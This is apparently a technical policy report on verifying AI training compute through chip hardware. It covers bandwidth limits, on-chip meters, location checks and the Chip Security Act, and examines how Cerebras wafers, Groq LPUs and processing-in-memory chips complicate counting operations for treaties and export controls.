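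The main advantage of taps is that inspectors could add some versions to existing data centres, even if they don't trust the AI chips. The strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip, because they have to capture its programs as well as the data. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from such a recording that a cluster ran only the declared job.

### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

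Another approach limits how fast chips can communicate. Each chip could exchange data freely within an approved group, called a pod, but only slowly with anything outside it. One proposal, which came out of a BIS request for comment, would set the outside limit at 1 gigabyte per second. This would allow ordinary use of a finished model but make it harder to combine many pods for training.

Suppose a pod contains 128 H100s. Together they have about 10 terabytes of HBM, so the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example, which takes up 0.8 terabytes, fits easily. At its peak rate, the pod could write about 160,000 word-pieces a second. At roughly four bytes each, that is 0.6 megabytes of text a second, less than a thousandth of the limit.

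Training across pods needs far more traffic. Suppose 78 of these pods, or about 10,000 chips, train the model together. In each step, every pod works on its own share of the examples, and then the pods combine their proposed changes to the weights. At two bytes per weight, each pod has to send out at least 800 gigabytes, which takes more than 13 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. If each step covers 16 million word-pieces, the computation takes only about 8 seconds at 50% utilisation, so the bandwidth limit would make the run about 100 times slower. A single pod would need about five years to perform 10^25 operations.

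These figures assume that the limit applies to the whole pod. If each chip could instead send 1 gigabyte per second out of the pod, the pod could send 128 gigabytes per second, and the exchange would take about 6 seconds. The limit would then slow training much less.

The pod size also has to depend on the chip. A Cerebras WSE-3 has about 16 times the peak rate of an H100, so a pod of 128 of them could perform 10^25 operations in under four months at the same utilisation.

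A bigger threat to this approach comes from new training methods in which each group of chips trains separately for a while before exchanging its changes. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers synchronised their machines only once every 38 minutes. On that schedule, even a 13-minute exchange would be tolerable, especially if the chips kept computing during it. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, but it is unclear how well the methods work for the largest models. A bandwidth limit would therefore make secret training less efficient, but inspectors couldn't treat it as proof that none took place.

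### How close these designs are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. "Near-term" means that engineers still have work to do but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it has no clear path to one. The ratings most relevant here are:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
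| Location checks using software | Near-term |
| Signed reports using existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Signed reports that could withstand attack by a state | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licence-checking blocks that can switch a chip off | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Limits on cluster size using outside network equipment | Near-term |
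| Bandwidth limits built into the chip | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began in January 2027, meters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security.

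How secure a meter must be depends on who might attack it. A company trying to avoid a licence fee would probably look for flaws in the firmware. A well-funded criminal group could also disturb a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a licence. A government laboratory could cut into a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive. Ansari therefore worries more about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip produced. For treaties, Ansari recommends chips that show evidence of tampering, since no chip can resist every attack.

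### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip's location has proved easier to check than what the chip does. In the leading method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. Someone faking a chip's location would have to steal its private key and use it on a computer in an approved location.

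Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The method doesn't depend on GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters, Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to track its own AI chips.

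US lawmakers have focused on location too. In 2025 Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist, wanted rules to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, which Foster and other members of Congress introduced that May, focuses on tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

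The bill is close to becoming law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this. Congress had not yet passed the package as of 5 December.

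A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that leave the United States. The mechanism could be a location signal, but periodic inspections would also be enough, and none of the options involves counting operations. Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive, and argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice.

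The bill may also miss some unusual chips. The version introduced in 2025 defined covered chips by their entries on the export-control list, including 3A090. If the final law does the same, an analog chip outside those entries won't need a security mechanism.

Chipmakers already have some of the software. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. It could show which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. It works with Nvidia's products, so another chipmaker would need its own version.

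### What would work on other kinds of chip

Some of these checks only need a small digital circuit and a connection to the outside world. Others need details of how a particular GPU works:

| Check | What it relies on | On other kinds of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A private key inside the chip | Carries over, if nobody can move the key to another device |
| Location | A signed reply and a network connection | Carries over |
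| Licence | A signature check and a way to stop the chip | Carries over, but a licence measured in FLOP may not |
| Signed log | A secure record of programs and times | Carries over, but inspectors have to learn how to read it |
| Running time | A reliable timer | Carries over |
| Operation counters | The events that one maker chose to count | Needs a new design |
| Weight snapshots | Digital weights at known places in memory | Depends on how the chip stores its weights |
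| Network taps and bandwidth limits | Traffic between separate chips | Weaker if most traffic stays inside one device |

Running time is the most useful count that carries over to other chips. Most chips have a clock that could drive a timer, and a maker could add one to a neuromorphic chip that has no common clock. A signed total of running time would be more reliable than an estimate from a meter on the server's power supply. But it gives only the time, L, in the formula for a training run, so inspectors would still need a peak rate and a utilisation figure to convert it into operations. If the chip has an agreed peak rate, multiplying that by the running time gives a firm upper limit on operations.

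A guarantee processor should adapt better than a built-in counter, because it reads instructions rather than measuring the circuits that execute them. Suppose an analog chip receives an instruction to multiply 512 inputs by a 512 × 512 grid of weights. The processor can count 262,144 multiply-accumulates, even though the chip performs them with currents. Operations could also be counted at the converters that turn those currents back into digital numbers. Counting from instructions is harder for a spiking network, because the instructions alone don't show how many spikes will occur.

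Each new type of chip, however, needs its own software to translate its instructions into operations, and inspectors have to trust that software. Some chips receive a whole program at the start and then run it with few further instructions. A guarantee processor beside such a chip would have to analyse the program in advance or read more of the chip's internal state.

### Would new chips make metering easier?

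A new type of chip has one clear advantage over GPUs because few are already in use. Millions of GPUs have no secure meter, and they would keep working for years even if Nvidia added one to new GPUs tomorrow. The maker of a new chip could include a meter in the first version it sells in large numbers, avoiding most of the four-year wait for deployment. It could also design the meter and the chip together, for instance by putting counters where firmware can't change them.

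Chip makers wouldn't need to invent all the security circuits themselves. The FlexHEG proposal recommends building on open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra together, which shows that rival companies can agree on common circuits for identity and secure boot. A small company could add the same circuits to its own chip.

It would be harder to agree on how to count operations. Nvidia can spread the cost of a secure meter over millions of chips, while a startup may sell only a few thousand and have few security specialists. Startups tend to have their own instruction sets and programming tools, and may change them with each new product. Inspectors would have to study every design separately, and a government might find it easier to plant a flaw in a small company's chip. Since someone trying to cheat can choose which chips to buy,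 one badly designed meter could weaken the whole system.

Few chipmakers have a reason to add a meter voluntarily. US lawmakers have some influence over American companies and anyone who uses the most advanced factories, but much less over a foreign company that makes analog chips on an older production line.

The case for building in checks early is therefore strongest for identity, location, licensing and running time, where one standard circuit could serve almost every kind of chip. For operation counts, the difficulty of metering many different designs is likely to outweigh the advantage of starting with new chips. A regulator could require the standard circuit now and accept operation counts only from chips whose meters independent experts have tested. For other chips, it would have to rely on running time and a cautious estimate of how many operations the chip could have performed.

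## Wafer-scale and SRAM-based chips

The unusual AI chips on sale in 2026 that most resemble GPUs are digital processors that hold their working data in SRAM instead of HBM. Cerebras makes one processor from a whole wafer, while Groq spreads a model over hundreds of small chips. Both designs multiply and add ordinary digital numbers, so inspectors can still count operations, but they would have more trouble accounting for chips, memory bandwidth and network traffic.

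### Cerebras's wafer and its external memory

The WSE-3 has 900,000 small cores arranged in a grid. Each core has 48 kilobytes of SRAM and exchanges messages only with its four nearest neighbours, according to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026). The chip has 44 gigabytes of SRAM in total. In its share prospectus, Cerebras (2026) gives the capacity of the network between the cores as 214 petabits per second, or about 27 million gigabytes per second.

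Connections off the wafer are far slower, at 150 gigabytes per second according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026). This traffic passes through programmable chips that translate Cerebras's own signals into Ethernet. The complete machine, the CS-3, consists of one wafer with its power supply, cooling and network connections. A conventional computer sends it programs and data.

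A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, more than three times what a wafer can hold. For training, Cerebras therefore keeps the weights in a separate memory system, MemoryX, and sends them to the wafers one layer at a time. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes the process. A network called SwarmX copies each layer's weights to every wafer. The wafers apply them to different examples from the same batch, then receive the next layer. On the backward pass, each wafer calculates how the weights should change and sends the changes back. SwarmX adds the changes together on the way to MemoryX, which updates the weights at the end of the step.

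The larger Jais 2 model has 68 layers of about a billion weights each. At two bytes per weight, a layer takes up about 2 gigabytes and could reach a wafer in about 14 milliseconds. No wafer has to hold the whole model, so developers can add wafers without dividing the model among them. The Jais team found that 64 wafers ran the job nearly 64 times as fast as one. Cerebras (2024) offers up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory and says its system can train models with up to 24 trillion weights.

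### Groq's many small chips

Groq's Language Processing Unit (LPU) also keeps its working data in SRAM, but each chip is small. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the capacity of a first-generation LPU at about 230 megabytes, so a 70-billion-weight model needs around 576 of them, filling nine racks. Together they can generate about 300 word-pieces a second for one user, roughly ten times the speed of an H100.

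Groq also schedules work differently. On a GPU, circuits decide during the job which task to run next, and a task may have to wait for data. Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, fixes in advance the clock cycle on which each instruction will run and where each number will be.

### When a chip skips multiplications

The architecture method gives the same total for these chips as for GPUs, because that total depends only on the model and its training data. The hardware total can be lower on a Cerebras wafer. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), which tested the previous generation of the wafer, reports that its cores compute only on non-zero data.

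This is a problem for the power-based method of accounting for a data centre, which assumes that the ratio of HFU to MFU can't fall below 1. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 model operations, counting every weight, but half the weights are zero. If the wafers skip the zeros, they might perform only 5 × 10^24 operations. Inspectors who assumed a ratio of 1 would attribute 10^25 operations to the run, so the developer could hide another 5 × 10^24.

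The chip-hour method has a similar problem, because a wafer that skips zeros can exceed 100% MFU when inspectors measure it against the dense peak. Cerebras's advertised peak is eight to ten times its dense peak. If inspectors used the advertised peak as a ceiling, the declared work would account for only an eighth to a tenth as many hours as it would at 100% of the dense peak.

Most large models have few weights that are exactly zero, so the error would usually be much smaller than this. Inspectors could also ask to count the zeros in saved copies of the weights. The problem should hardly arise on a Groq chip, since its fixed schedule leaves little room to skip work on zeros.

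### Counting chips, racks and memory

Counting chips would treat a WSE-3 and a Groq LPU as equal, although the wafer has about 80 times the LPU's peak 16-bit throughput and 190 times its memory. Published lists don't establish which unit to use instead. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists Cerebras's products as whole systems, most of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs as cards, and Groq's product once as a card and once as a system.

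Even counting systems of the same brand can mislead. A CS-3 has one wafer, but its successor, the CS-4, is a rack of three wafers that each run twice as fast. As ServeTheHome points out, one CS-4 rack can therefore do the work of six CS-3 systems, or about three CS-3 racks with two wafers each.

The CS-4's wafer, the WSE-3 Turbo, has the same number of transistors and cores and the same amount of SRAM as its predecessor. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites a report by The Register that Cerebras had only raised the existing chip's clock speed, from about 1.4 to 2.8 billion cycles per second. An inspector who identified the silicon correctly could still underestimate its peak performance by half. AI chip registries would need to record the clock speed and check it periodically, for instance against the machine's power use.

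Physical inspection of the circuits is also harder. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras makes 970,000 cores on each wafer and enables 900,000, to allow for defects. It changes the upper wiring layers for every batch to route around faulty cores. Two untampered wafers from different batches would therefore not match layer by layer, and inspectors would need a reference design that allows for these differences.

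Measures based on HBM give zero for Cerebras and Groq chips. A Cerebras CS-3 has conventional memory nearby, including a server with 6 terabytes of DRAM for storing users' conversations, but none of it is HBM. An inspector who looked for AI computing by tracing HBM shipments would miss whole rooms of either company's hardware.

Electricity use is a better clue. A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent of dense peak performance, compared with 0.7 for an H100. A 10-megawatt site, which satellites can reliably find, could power at most 400 wafers, equal in peak performance to about 6,300 H100s. Wafers also need colder water than Nvidia's latest racks, and Cerebras's Oklahoma data centre has a large chiller plant to supply it.

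### What a tap would record

In a wafer-scale chip, much of the traffic that a tap could record in a GPU cluster stays inside the wafer. The WSE-3's internal network can carry about 180,000 times as much data as its external connections. A tap on those connections would miss nearly all the partial results that the cores exchange.

Weight streaming gives inspectors a clearer place to monitor training, because the weights, the changes to them and the training text all have to enter or leave the wafers. By tapping those connections, inspectors could work out the number of weights, P, and the number of training steps. They could also count the tokens in each step to calculate D, the total number read in training, which is normally the hardest part of the architecture formula to confirm.

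In the second phase of training its 70-billion-weight model, the Jais team used batches of 1,920 examples, each up to 8,192 word-pieces long, or about 15.7 million word-pieces per step. If a tap recorded 140,000 such steps, the number of word-pieces processed, D, would be 2.2 trillion, and the run would have taken about 9.2 × 10^23 operations. At four bytes per word-piece, the training text would take up less than 9 terabytes, so inspectors could store it on a single hard disk.

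The weights are bulkier, at 140 gigabytes for each pass through the network. But every wafer receives the same weights, so inspectors need only record one copy. That stream and the returning changes would come to at most 300 gigabytes per second. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives the previous wafer a peak of 7,500 trillion operations per second, so 64 of them match about 485 H100s. The links of that many H100s could carry roughly 1,500 times as much data.

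Weight streaming would also limit one way of hiding training from a tap. Groups of GPUs can train separately for a long time before they exchange weight updates, but a wafer that discards each layer's weights after use has to fetch them again at every step. A developer could still train several groups of wafers separately, each with its own MemoryX, so inspectors would need a tap in each group.

A tap between MemoryX and the wafers has three weaknesses:

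- The operator could encrypt the stream, so the inspectors would need the keys or a tap on the unencrypted side.
- A small model could stay on the wafer. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, their changes and running averages, so 44 gigabytes would be enough for a model with nearly 3 billion weights.
- Some traffic could take another route. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* describes direct links between wafers that bypass the network switches, where an inspector might otherwise have placed a tap.

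The programmable chips at the edge of the wafer would be a better place for the tap, because all outside traffic passes through them. But Cerebras designed the ones in the CS-4 so that engineers can upgrade them in the field. An operator might be able to tamper with them the same way, so inspectors would need to control their firmware.

Weight streaming is much less helpful for inference, because Cerebras keeps the weights in SRAM to generate text quickly. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) explains that a model too large for one wafer is divided by layers, so each token passes from wafer to wafer. Inspectors could estimate compute by counting the tokens that pass between wafers and multiplying by two operations per active weight. They would have to learn the number of weights some other way, such as by recording the model when the operator loads it.

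### A timetable fixed in advance

Groq's scheduling could remove much of the guesswork about utilisation. Suppose the compiler produces a program that takes exactly one millisecond to run and performs 3 × 10^11 operations. A chip can run it at most 3.6 million times in an hour. If the operator's records show 3.5 million runs, the declared runs account for 3,500 seconds and 1.05 × 10^18 operations. The chip could perform at most 7.5 × 10^16 more operations in the remaining 100 seconds, given the LPU's 8-bit peak of 750 trillion per second.

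On a GPU, inspectors would have to estimate how long the same work should have taken. With a fixed timetable, they can read the time directly, but only if they know which program ran. The program in this example uses 40% of the chip's peak, so an operator could fill the idle slots with secret work without increasing the running time. Inspectors would therefore have to compile the declared model themselves and check the result against a signed fingerprint of the program that the chip loaded.

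The timetable also doesn't show how often the program ran. A chatbot's replies vary in length, and in a mixture-of-experts model the data determines which sub-networks process each token. If the operator has a separate program for each case, inspectors need a log of every run.

Replay should be easier as well. If every addition happens in a fixed order, a second LPU with the same program and inputs should produce exactly the same output, apart from hardware faults. Inspectors could check a large model without 576 trusted chips by recording the data entering and leaving one chip and repeating only that chip's part. Because the outputs should match bit for bit, inspectors also wouldn't need to allow for rounding differences that could hide a small deliberate change.

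The evidence for this comes mainly from the chip's design. Patel and Singh call Groq's execution "fully deterministic" and say the chip needs no circuits to settle conflicts between tasks during a job. That makes predictable timing and exact replay plausible, but it doesn't show that either would work against an operator who wants to cheat. An independent laboratory could run the same program many times on different LPUs, compare every output bit, and check the running times against the compiler's prediction.

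Cerebras's wafers are less predictable because their cores start work when data arrives and skip zeros, so the running time can depend on the data. Before relying on exact replay, inspectors would have to test whether the cores always add numbers in the same order.

### One wafer in H100-equivalents

Analysts often convert other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak performance by that of an H100. For GPUs, the choice of measure makes a modest difference. An H200 equals one H100 by peak performance and 1.4 by memory bandwidth. For one WSE-3 the answers are much further apart:

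| Measure | One WSE-3 | One H100 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory (SRAM or HBM) | 44 GB | 80 GB | 0.55 |
| Training throughput, projected | 4.1 × 10^20 operations a day | 4.3 × 10^19 operations a day | 10 |
| Dense 16-bit peak | 15,600 trillion operations per second | 990 trillion | 16 |
| Text generation for one user | 500 word-pieces per second | 30 | 17 |
| Advertised sparse 16-bit peak | 125,000 trillion operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 63 |
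| Memory bandwidth | 21 million GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 6,300 |

The training figure comes from Cerebras's 2024 claim that 2,048 CS-3 systems could train Llama 70B in a day. If the company meant Llama 2, the run would take about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The comparison assumes an H100 runs at 50% utilisation. Cerebras's claim is a projection, so a measured run might give a different result.

The text-generation figure is based on a working service, for which *Jais 2* reports up to 2,000 tokens per second from the 70-billion-parameter model on Cerebras hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs at least four wafers, which gives at most 500 tokens per second per wafer. The H100 figure of 30 tokens per second comes from Patel and Singh's comparison with Groq. The two measurements use different models and software, and both are speeds for a single user. An H100 could serve many users at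 once and produce far more text in total, so this ratio would be a poor guide to how many H100s a wafer can replace.

The peak figure is uncertain too. Xie and colleagues get 15,600 trillion by dividing Cerebras's advertised figure by eight. The Next Web gives a dense peak of 25,000 trillion for the faster WSE-3 Turbo, which implies 12,500 trillion, or 13 H100s, for the original WSE-3. The estimate used for the export rating assumed that the original runs at 1.1 billion clock cycles per second. If it instead runs at 1.4 billion, its peak is about 20,000 trillion, or 20 H100s.

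Comparing mismatched peak figures can give very different ratios between the wafer and the H100. Dividing the wafer's sparse peak by the H100's dense peak gives 126. Wccftech's *Cerebras Intros 3rd Gen Wafer-Scale Chip For AI* gets about 31 by comparing the wafer's 16-bit figure with an H100 peak of around 4,000 trillion operations per second, which is Nvidia's sparse rate for 8-bit numbers.

Dense peak is the most sensible of these measures for a rule about training, because training large models depends mainly on arithmetic and the dense peak is fairly close to the training projection. Memory bandwidth is a better guide to how fast a chip can generate text for one user, but even there it overstates the wafer's advantage, since the wafer has 6,300 times the bandwidth of an H100 but is far less than 6,300 times as fast.

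### A treaty limit on clusters

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting the development of more capable AI, published a draft treaty that would bring clusters above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Suppose a treaty adopted that limit without fixing the conversion. The number of devices that an owner could connect without exceeding it would depend on the measure:

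| Measure | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo | First-generation Groq LPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit peak | 1 | 0 | 84 |
| Main memory | 29 | 29 | 5,565 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single WSE-3 is about 15.8 H100-equivalents by dense peak performance, just under the treaty's limit. The other estimates of its peak would put it at 13 or 20 H100-equivalents, so the owner couldn't tell whether the treaty applied. A single WSE-3 Turbo would exceed the limit.

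One exempt wafer poses little danger, because a WSE-3 at 50% utilisation would need about 40 years to perform 10^25 operations. The memory measure would be a more serious mistake, since it would exempt 29 wafers with the combined peak performance of about 460 H100s. The bandwidth measure is too broad. It would cover a single LPU, which has less than a fifth of an H100's 16-bit peak performance.

A limit based on dense peak would still cover installations that run the largest models. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, needs at least 20 wafers to handle its longest inputs and about 40 to serve 256 requests at a time. Twenty wafers equal about 315 H100s. Groq's 576-chip installation would also exceed the limit, at about 109 H100-equivalents by 16-bit peak, or nearly 13,800 by memory bandwidth.

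Treaty drafters could avoid most of the confusion by naming the number format, specifying dense operations, and publishing an agreed rating for each chip at its maximum clock speed. They would also need to define a cluster by its total performance, because a definition that covered only groups of two or more connected chips would exclude a single wafer, however powerful the next generation became.

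### Training on Cerebras systems

Developers have trained complete language models on Cerebras's wafers, though the documented runs are small by the standards of 2026. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) described an early family of models and a test of weight streaming on models larger than GPT-3's 175 billion weights. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) reported a final training run on 16 CS-2 systems, the generation before the CS-3.

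Jais 2 was trained on up to 64 CS-2 systems. The main training phase of its 70-billion-parameter model covered about 2.2 trillion tokens and took roughly 9.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. At 50% utilisation, 64 systems would have needed about 44 days.

The last stage of reinforcement learning ran on Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs. To account for the whole model, an inspector would have to combine records from different kinds of hardware and check that no stage was missing. A cloud company that rented out only the wafers or only the GPUs could confirm only the stages that ran on its hardware.

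Cerebras's website, *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026), advertises the WSE-3 Turbo for both training and inference. The company said in 2024 that customers could connect up to 2,048 CS-3 systems. A cluster of that size would have the peak dense throughput of about 32,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 operations in about 72 days at 50% utilisation.

### Inference deals and deployments

Most of the growth has been in inference. In January 2026, Cerebras announced that OpenAI would deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems. Some reports valued the deal at more than $10 billion, but Cerebras's May prospectus put it above $20 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the purchase as inference infrastructure and reports that OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion. In August, OpenAI launched an "Ultrafast" mode that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware, roughly 14 times faster than usual,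 according to The Next Web.

At 25 kilowatts each, 750 megawatts could power 30,000 WSE-3 wafers. Their peak dense compute would equal that of about 470,000 H100s. Their memory bandwidth would equal that of 188 million H100s, more than nine times the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The actual number of wafers would be lower because cooling and other equipment would use some of the power.

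Amazon's cloud business began a partnership with Cerebras in March 2026. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) reports that a deal with Microsoft could bring Cerebras revenue from early 2027. Cerebras increasingly rents out its machines instead of selling them. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned $142 million from cloud and other services and $69 million from hardware, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). The shift to renting helps inspectors because cloud companies keep billing records.

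In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to a non-exclusive licence for Groq's technology, at a reported price of $20 billion, and Groq's founder and core engineers joined Nvidia. The later LPU3 has about 500 megabytes of SRAM. Nvidia markets its LPUs for use alongside GPUs, whose HBM makes up for the LPUs' small memory.

In May 2026, news reports said Anthropic was also in talks to buy SRAM-based inference chips from Fractile, a startup that puts memory and arithmetic circuits on the same die.

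Many of these systems divide a single request between different kinds of chip. Cerebras designed the CS-4 to work with AMD or Amazon chips, which would process a user's prompt and pass the results to a wafer that generates the reply. Inspectors would need counts from both kinds of chip, but they could estimate the prompt's length from the amount of data transferred between them. For a model like Llama 3 70B, the transferred data is about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a transfer of 3.3 gigabytes suggests a prompt of about 10,000 tokens.

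Chips sold for inference can also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large amounts of text, and other chips then use the results to adjust its weights. Fast SRAM-based chips are well suited to generating the text. If inspectors exclude all hours on these chips as inference, they could miss a large share of a training run, including operations that count towards the EU threshold.

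## Chips that compute inside memory

Cerebras and Groq put fast memory close to their arithmetic circuits, but the processor still does all the arithmetic. Other designers have moved some or all of the arithmetic into the memory, because fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take far more energy than multiplying it. The model needs the same number of operations either way, but the counters and traffic measurements that inspectors would use on a GPU can miss work done in its memory.

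### Near the banks or in the array

In a conventional computer, the processor computes and the memory only stores data. *A Modern Primer on Processing-In-Memory* (Mutlu, Ghose and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to compute in or near the memory. Designers can add processing circuits close to the memory cells, or they can compute using the electrical behaviour of the cells themselves.

The main DRAM products take the first approach. A DRAM chip divides its cells into banks that can work in parallel, and together they can supply data much faster than the chip's external connections can carry it. Samsung's HBM-PIM, announced in 2021, has small 16-bit floating-point units beside the banks of an HBM stack. Together, these units perform about 1.2 trillion operations per second. SK hynix's GDDR6-AiM does much the same in graphics memory, at about 1 trillion operations per second per chip, and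 SK hynix has built cards with 32 of these chips for running language models. The French company UPMEM put small general-purpose processors beside the banks of ordinary server memory, so a server with 20 of its memory modules has 2,560 extra processors.

Designs that compute inside the memory array mostly use SRAM. GSI Technology's Gemini-II can switch on several rows of cells at once, so the wire that normally reads out one bit carries a logical combination of several bits. The Corsair card from d-Matrix, an American startup, multiplies numbers inside the SRAM arrays that hold the weights, and d-Matrix advertises 2,400 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Both produce exact digital results, unlike the analog arrays that add up electric currents.

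TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, presented a 2-nanometre digital test chip of this kind in 2026. The VLSI Symposium, a chip-design conference, lists its performance at up to 511.9 trillion operations per second per square millimetre. Even if those operations used one-bit inputs, about 3 mm² of this circuitry would have a TPP of 1,600, the lowest that US export controls cover. A complete chip would also need room for control circuits and connections, so it would perform fewer operations per square millimetre. TSMC generated the circuits with a compiler, a tool that produces memory blocks to a designer's specification. Designers could therefore add them to otherwise ordinary chips, and an inspector scanning a chip's layers would have to recognise arithmetic circuits among the memory cells.

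IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip with 256 cores, each with its own memory and multiplier. It keeps a model's weights on the chip. *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (Modha, Debole and colleagues, 2023) says that NorthPole appears from the outside as "an active memory chip".

### What counters and memory traffic miss

If a GPU used memory like Samsung's, it would send a command, and units in the memory would multiply the stored weights by the inputs and return only the results. The GPU's own counters for floating-point operations would not register those multiplications.

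Inspectors could instead count the commands the main processor sends, since Samsung's and SK hynix's designs do arithmetic only in response to those commands. UPMEM's processors run their own programs once started, so inspectors would need to know which program each one ran and for how long.

Today's products would add little to the count of training compute. Five of Samsung's stacks, the number on a standard H100, could perform about 6 trillion operations per second, or 0.6% of the H100's peak. Even 100,000 stacks running at full speed would need more than two and a half years to perform 10^25 operations.

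During inference, by contrast, the GPU's arithmetic circuits are often nearly idle. In an IBM test of a model with 3 billion parameters, an H100 serving one user generated 406 tokens a second, which takes about 2.4 trillion operations a second. In principle, five memory stacks could do all that work while the GPU's counters recorded almost none of it.

Estimates based on memory traffic could go even further wrong. Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, use a ratio called arithmetic intensity:

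arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes moved

If inspectors know this ratio for a job, they can multiply it by the measured traffic to estimate operations. The earlier layer, with a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights, needs 33.6 million operations per token. At 8 bits per weight, a conventional chip fetches 16.8 megabytes, so it performs about 2 operations per byte.

If the memory does the multiplication, the weights stay where they are. Only about 4 kilobytes of inputs go in and 4 kilobytes of results come out, at 8 bits per result. An inspector who still assumed 2 operations per byte moved would calculate about 16,000 operations, when the chip had performed 33.6 million.

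Reading weights from closer memory also saves energy. In an example by Verhelst and colleagues, an operation uses 0.5 picojoules, while reading a byte uses 100 from the most distant memory and 3 from a closer one. The layer's arithmetic then takes 0.017 millijoules, and fetching the weights adds 1.7 millijoules from the distant memory or 0.05 from the closer one. Using the closer memory therefore cuts the total by a factor of about 25 without changing the number of operations. An inspector who estimated the work from energy use, applying a GPU's figure for operations per joule, would badly underestimate it.

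GSI gives a larger example in *Matrix Multiplication and Efficiency of Multimodal LLM with Gemini-II* (2026). It estimates that one large matrix multiplication would move about 350 megabytes to and from the Gemini-II's external memory, compared with 4.9 gigabytes on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small GPU computer for robots and cameras. Each chip would perform about 1.4 × 10^11 operations. GSI, which sells the Gemini-II, calculated these figures rather than measuring them, and a GPU might reuse more data from its caches than GSI assumes.

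Memory that computes may therefore need its own rating. One of SK hynix's chips has a TPP of about 16, so export controls on processors would not cover it. According to CustomsMobile, exporters applying for a licence for AI hardware must add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in the item, so a card with 32 of these chips would have a total of 512. But no single chip comes near the threshold that would require the application. About 1,000 of these chips have the same combined TPP as an H100, and a registry that listed only processors would omit them.

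A meter is easier to add to HBM than to ordinary memory chips. Mutlu and colleagues note that HBM stacks include a logic layer beneath the memory, where designers can add processing circuits. A counter and a private key could go there too. Ordinary memory chips have no such layer, so the simplest place to count their commands is the memory controller, which is usually part of the main processor.

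### What counts as one operation

The Gemini-II shows how much a chip's operation count can depend on how an operation is defined. It has 2^20 (about a million) tiny processors, each of which can add one pair of bits per clock cycle, including any carried bit. At 1.2 billion cycles per second, they perform about 1.26 × 10^15 one-bit additions per second.

To multiply two numbers, the chip has to combine every bit of one with every bit of the other. GSI Technology gives the cost of a multiply-accumulate as:

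steps = n × m + k

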